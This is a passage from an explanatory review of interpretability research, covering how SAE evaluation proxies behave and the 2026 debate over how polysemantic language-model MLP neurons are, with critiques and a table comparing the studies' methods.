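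|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on a trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unlike autointerp, these scores clearly separate trained models from random ones. They were also better for SAEs with 8,192 latents than for those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on sparsity and loss recovered. The linear probes show that the trained models represented nearly all of the facts, so the SAEs' low coverage isn't due to missing information.

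Karvonen and colleagues describe coverage as a measure of monosemanticity, but it depends on only the best latent for each fact. An SAE with 768 excellent latents and thousands of polysemantic ones would get a perfect score. A monosemantic latent can also lower coverage if its concept is not on the list. Suppose a latent fires only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4. Both pieces are always present when it fires, so it helps to reconstruct the board. But if the knight is often on f3 without the pawn, the latent misses many cases and has a low F1 for the knight. Such latents could explain why the chess SAEs scored so much higher on reconstruction than on coverage.

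Knowing the rules of chess doesn't settle whether such a latent merges two concepts or represents one, the same question that arose for French contracts. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the list, and the model may use a different one. As in the earlier Othello study, latents usually distinguished "mine" from "yours" rather than black from white, so the researchers used only activations from just before White's moves.

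### What carries over to a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. The artificial data satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. The same argument applies to proxies. If SCR ranks a perfect SAE below flawed ones when the concepts are linear and the labels are correct, there is no reason to trust it when neither is certain.

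The weak point in this argument is that artificial data are easier than real data only in some respects. For example, if language models have fewer overlapping concepts than Korznikov and colleagues assumed, SAEs could fail on the artificial data and still work on real data. Failures that do not depend on such assumptions are therefore the most informative. If the explanation above is right, the perfect SAE's ranking in Chanin's test is one such failure, because it comes from removing a fixed number of latents and would occur wherever a concept has fewer latents than that.

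A proxy that works on artificial concepts will work on real ones only if the real ones behave similarly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how many concepts a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or how hierarchical and crowded they are. Some concepts may not be linear, such as the days of the week, which form a circle, and real concepts may differ from artificial ones in other ways that nobody has thought to include.

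Several findings from language models also appear in SynthSAEBench-16k, which is some evidence that the dataset resembles language model activations. For example, SAEs perform worse than supervised probes, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well. But many different datasets could produce these results. Matryoshka SAEs also succeed in both settings despite their poor reconstructions, but using this match to support the SAEBench scores is partly circular, because researchers know about that success in language models mainly from SAEBench.

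A proxy would be more credible if it tracked $P$ across many artificial datasets with different co-occurrence laws, numbers of concepts and degrees of crowding. Chanin's three variants are a small step in this direction. They show that a modest change in how often concepts fire can alter what sparse probing responds to.

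## How polysemantic are the neurons of current language models?

Neurons in language models look far less polysemantic in studies from 2026 than in earlier ones, but much of the difference comes from what researchers measure. PRISM, which compares descriptions of the texts that activate a neuron, made the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B look extremely polysemantic. In November 2026, two researchers instead measured what neurons add to a model's output. They found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases, and their main example is a neuron from a version of the same model.

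### Neurons with two poles

The dispute concerns the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron). Each block reads the residual stream, the running sum of everything earlier blocks have computed, and adds its own results to it. In most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u , \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}} .$$

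The gate $g$ and the value $u$ are both weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive values of $g$ almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is the neuron's own vector and is the same for every input.

If the gate is 3 and $u$ is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If $u$ is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts $w$ as strongly as it added it before. If the gate is −3, the activation has a size of only about 0.3, whether $u$ is 2 or −2. So a neuron can respond strongly to two different sets of inputs, called its poles, one with positive activations and one with negative activations.

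Scoring each pole separately is reasonable in a comparison with SAEs, because an ordinary SAE latent is never negative, so an SAE would need two latents to represent both poles. But it makes neurons look less polysemantic than scoring them whole. A neuron that responds to French at one pole and to contracts at the other has two monosemantic poles, even though it would count as polysemantic if scored whole. If 90% of poles were monosemantic and a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have two monosemantic poles, and most of those neurons might still respond to two unrelated concepts.

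### The estimate of 90%

The best-known figure comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay by a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who also co-wrote *Zoom In*. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, often with minor related uses. Around 7% do two related things, and the remaining 2–4% or so are still unexplained.

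Earlier figures were far lower. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not show how much more interpretable the neurons themselves have become.

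Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends heavily on choices, especially how far down a neuron's activation range one looks. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata describes the score as a rough indicator that early reviewers wanted, and warns against optimising for it.

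Some apparent second functions also disappear on inspection. An automated tool flagged seemingly unrelated firings of the Titanic neuron, but many of them came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. This is a good reason to distrust crude tools, but closer inspection risks the opposite error, because someone who keeps looking for a link between two groups of texts will often find one, whether or not the network uses it. A fair audit would need to show the same judges some mixtures of texts from different neurons, to measure how often they see one function where there are two.

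### How a neuron acquires its meanings

Cammarata cares most about why several things share a neuron, and proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization" rather than superposition. In recursive generalization, a neuron comes to detect offshoots of what it first detected, and then offshoots of those, as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Under superposition, unrelated concepts would share a neuron because they rarely interfere, so the combination would be close to arbitrary.

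Each new meaning in that chain is related to the one before it, but the tenth may have nothing to do with the first. A researcher who sees only the finished neuron would then call it polysemantic, and would be right by the usual definition. The neuron's history explains how it acquired these meanings, but a monitor that relied on the neuron would still raise false alarms.

The same question applies to the classic neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was misread, and attributes the network's messy late layers to faults in its architecture that weak interpretability tools made look worse. The evidence is that retraining the network with an improved architecture, but the same size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Researchers had previously found almost none that were. Versions across a 300-fold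 range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

This is a serious problem for the view that networks with too few neurons must represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron. It is weaker evidence about the original network. When Cammarata retrained the old architecture and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, they turned out to be spreading to neighbouring concepts, but the original cat-and-car neuron still responds to both cats and cars.

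In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit from *Zoom In* that seemed to spread a car signal across dog neurons. Cammarata now argues that the network was not storing the car signal in that combination of neurons, because no later neuron recovers it from them. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, another old image classifier (2012), explanations that use single neurons are less complete and harder to understand than explanations that use principal components. This fits Cammarata's view that older architectures were messier, but it also shows that neurons are not guaranteed to be legible.

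### Grouping firings by circuit

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) point out that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what one counts as a single concept. To avoid judging whether two topics are related, they look at the computation around each firing of a neuron in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trace which earlier neurons drove the firing and which later neurons used the result. They then cluster these small circuits and treat each cluster as a mode of the neuron.

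They found that most neurons have a single mode or one whose causal effect is by far the largest, and that the rest have only a few modes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. One of their examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. People could reasonably disagree about whether the two modes are related, since Colorado has tornadoes and the words end in the same three letters, but counting modes doesn't require settling that.

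This method makes a different assumption, though. It treats two firings as the same mode if similar neurons surround them, but those neighbours may be polysemantic as well. If the same ten mixed neurons drove a unit for both recipes and contracts, the two uses would look like one mode. The comparison with random directions that Tigges and colleagues include is important because a low number of modes would mean little if a random direction had equally few. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that the top sentences for random directions in BERT looked as coherent as those for its real coordinates.

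Tigges and colleagues also tested whether they could ignore weak activations. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This test is a real advance over most earlier proxies, which assumed that strong activations are the ones that matter. But the loss is an average, and it would rise by the same amount if the loss doubled on 2.9% of typical tokens and stayed the same on the rest. The weak activations could therefore still be essential for some kinds of text.

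AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate against random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activations token by token from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that switching it off had caused, measured against the most that could be repaired.
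- A model wrote new text to activate the neuron, which then fired more strongly than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests because it gives more weight to errors where the neuron matters more to the model. The detection test is lenient, like the versions of autointerp that use random passages. Half its passages are random, so accuracy could reach 95% even if a tenth of the firings came from concepts missing from the description. A description that lists two modes can also pass all three tests, so these results are stronger evidence that short descriptions work than that each neuron does one thing.

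### Small circuits of neurons

Neurons had already done well in an earlier comparison with SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that controls whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb. On 40 new pairs they calculated

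$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit only}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full model}} - m_{\text{none}}} ,$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference with every unit at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the model with no units by 0, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula for the model with only the circuit removed, and should be near 0.

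About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, which is about as few as with SAE latents. The number was this small because Arora and colleagues used a better method for estimating each unit's effect, and because they used the neurons' activations, whereas earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output. Even with the older estimation method, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Some earlier evidence against "neurons" was therefore about output coordinates, which there was no reason to expect to be meaningful, since no nonlinear function is applied to each of them separately.

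*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives theoretical reasons for the same contrast. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, the same model can have clean neurons and crowded concept directions, and SAEs may still be useful for the residual stream.

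Arora and colleagues show that researchers can trace a behaviour through neurons without needing many more units than with an SAE, and without the SAE's reconstruction error. They do not claim that the neurons are monosemantic, and a small circuit would not show this. A neuron that tracks plural subjects and also responds to Bible passages would work perfectly on the test sentences, because none of them is a Bible passage.

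### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, report the lowest figure for polysemanticity in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They start from what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which fires for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

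This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds $-w$. Someone who interpreted $w$ without checking the activation's sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

To interpret such vectors, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It computes a vector for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary by averaging, over many texts, how small changes in a layer affect the model's likely later output. They can then match a neuron's output vector with words. By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving a neuron's output to other layers, where it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

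The share of cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts can differ from the share of neurons that ever do so. If every neuron did so on one firing in a hundred, the share of cases would be 1%, but the share of neurons would be 100%.

This test may also miss a contribution that no word expresses, such as a signal that a quotation is still open, because the J-lens describes vectors in terms of vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions corrupt the lens's averages with noise, and that the lens reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably when it mostly discards those positions. Repeating the count with the improved lens would show how much the 1% figure depends on the version of the lens used.

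More fundamentally, one vector may not always have one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. A neuron adds the same vector at many strengths, so it could in principle also have unrelated effects at different strengths. But Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, and ordinary neurons may rarely do so. Comparing a neuron's effects at several strengths would test this directly.

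### Many topics, one contribution

Studies of inputs and outputs can disagree about a neuron without either being wrong. The "John" neuron fires on two unrelated topics, so a proxy that clusters its strongest inputs would probably find two groups. But its output vector is fixed, and it can't add one vector for passwords and another for the Gospels. If that vector points mainly to "John", the neuron contributes one thing wherever it fires. (The "bank" neuron discussed earlier was similar, except that there the shared word was in the input.)

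The reverse is also possible, as the second of these three neurons shows. The first is real, and the other two are simplified.

| Fires on | Adds | Judged by inputs | Judged by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password cracking and the Gospels | "John" | polysemantic | monosemantic |
| French contracts only | "in French" plus "is a contract" | monosemantic | polysemantic |
| Cats and cars | "cat" plus "car" | polysemantic | polysemantic |

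The exact measure $P$ resembles the output view, because it depends on the vector a unit adds and not on when the unit fires. For output vectors, $P$ would be 0.5 for the second neuron if the two concepts were at right angles and equally strong. It would be 0 for the "John" neuron if the list of concepts included the name, but not if the list had only two separate people called John. We would therefore still have to decide which concepts belong on the list.

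For monitoring, a neuron's inputs matter, and a detector for password cracking that also fires on the Gospels would be a poor one. For steering a model, the neuron's output matters more. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons for both uses. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results would be expected if neurons had cleaner outputs than inputs, although the trained classifiers also had the advantage of labels.

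### Does size or routing change the result?

Tigges and colleagues found their sparsity result in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critique of their work, tested whether the result holds in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share of neurons needed fell with size, but the number needed rose because larger models have many more neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

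A full account of one prediction would therefore be very long, but this does not show that the neurons are polysemantic, since a model could need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear meaning. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so the figure is about 4,600 neurons per layer, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The comparison is loose because an SAE loses information that the neurons keep. In the terms used for SAEs, neurons have a high rate and no distortion unless some are removed. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found were much smaller because they covered a single behaviour.

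The 2.9% result also left out the shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%, and did not touch those in the shared expert. When inneratom-ai counted these too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% with all the neurons ranked together.

In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. If a router sends an expert only computer code, a neuron there that would also respond to recipes looks selective for code because it never receives a recipe. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity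 in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

Because the router is part of the model, a neuron that never receives recipes is selective in practice when the model runs, but it would be misleading to attribute that selectivity to the neuron alone. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the effect may be smaller because routing depends much less on token identity.

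### Which texts did the researchers use?

Another critic, testingthewaters, argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that the choice of texts determines the result. The critic asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire studies used, and points out that interpretability is supposed to help with situations nobody anticipated. The post lists harder cases: patterns a model must learn within the prompt, random words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

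A neuron could have one role on web pages and another on jailbreaks, and the second would hardly affect an average over web pages. This is a reasonable worry because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same coordinate appeared to mean different things in different collections of text. Such neurons would not undermine the finding that neurons are mostly clean on ordinary text. As a simple standard, testingthewaters suggests asking whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is more informative than reading the prompt.

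### Comparing the evidence

Part of the disagreement is about what "monosemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria that researchers use: a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or cannot be split into smaller components. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron does not fire on a coherent set of inputs but arguably plays a single causal role.

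| | Cammarata | Tigges and colleagues | Shone and Dunlap | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (main example) | Llama 3.1 8B |
| What they scored | one pole of a neuron | the modes of a neuron | a neuron's contribution in one case | a set of neurons |
| What counts as unrelated | no sensible link between the uses | different surrounding circuits | different concepts in the output | not tested |
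| Data | mainly strong activations | mainly strong activations | sampled cases | short template sentences |
| Baseline | none given with the estimate | random directions, random text | none given with the 1% figure | SAE latents, average activations |
| Main result | about 90% have one main job | most have one dominant mode | two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer | about 200 neurons control one behaviour |

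These results measure different quantities, so averaging them would not be meaningful. Tigges and colleagues provide the strongest validation, using interventions, predictions and a baseline, though on only one model. Shone and Dunlap's interventions support their interpretation of what neurons do, but their count also depends on the J-lens and on a judgement about which concepts are unrelated. Cammarata's figure has the least support because it summarises preliminary audits. inneratom-ai plan to test the figure with a labelling study.

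The studies used different models and units, so they also don't show how often the measures would disagree about the same neuron. Scoring one random sample of neurons by inputs, modes and outputs would show this, provided the sample included some deliberately mixed units. A researcher could make a mixed unit by pooling the activations of two unrelated neurons and treating them as one neuron. If a method still classified most mixed units as monosemantic, its low estimate of polysemanticity in real neurons would be weak evidence.
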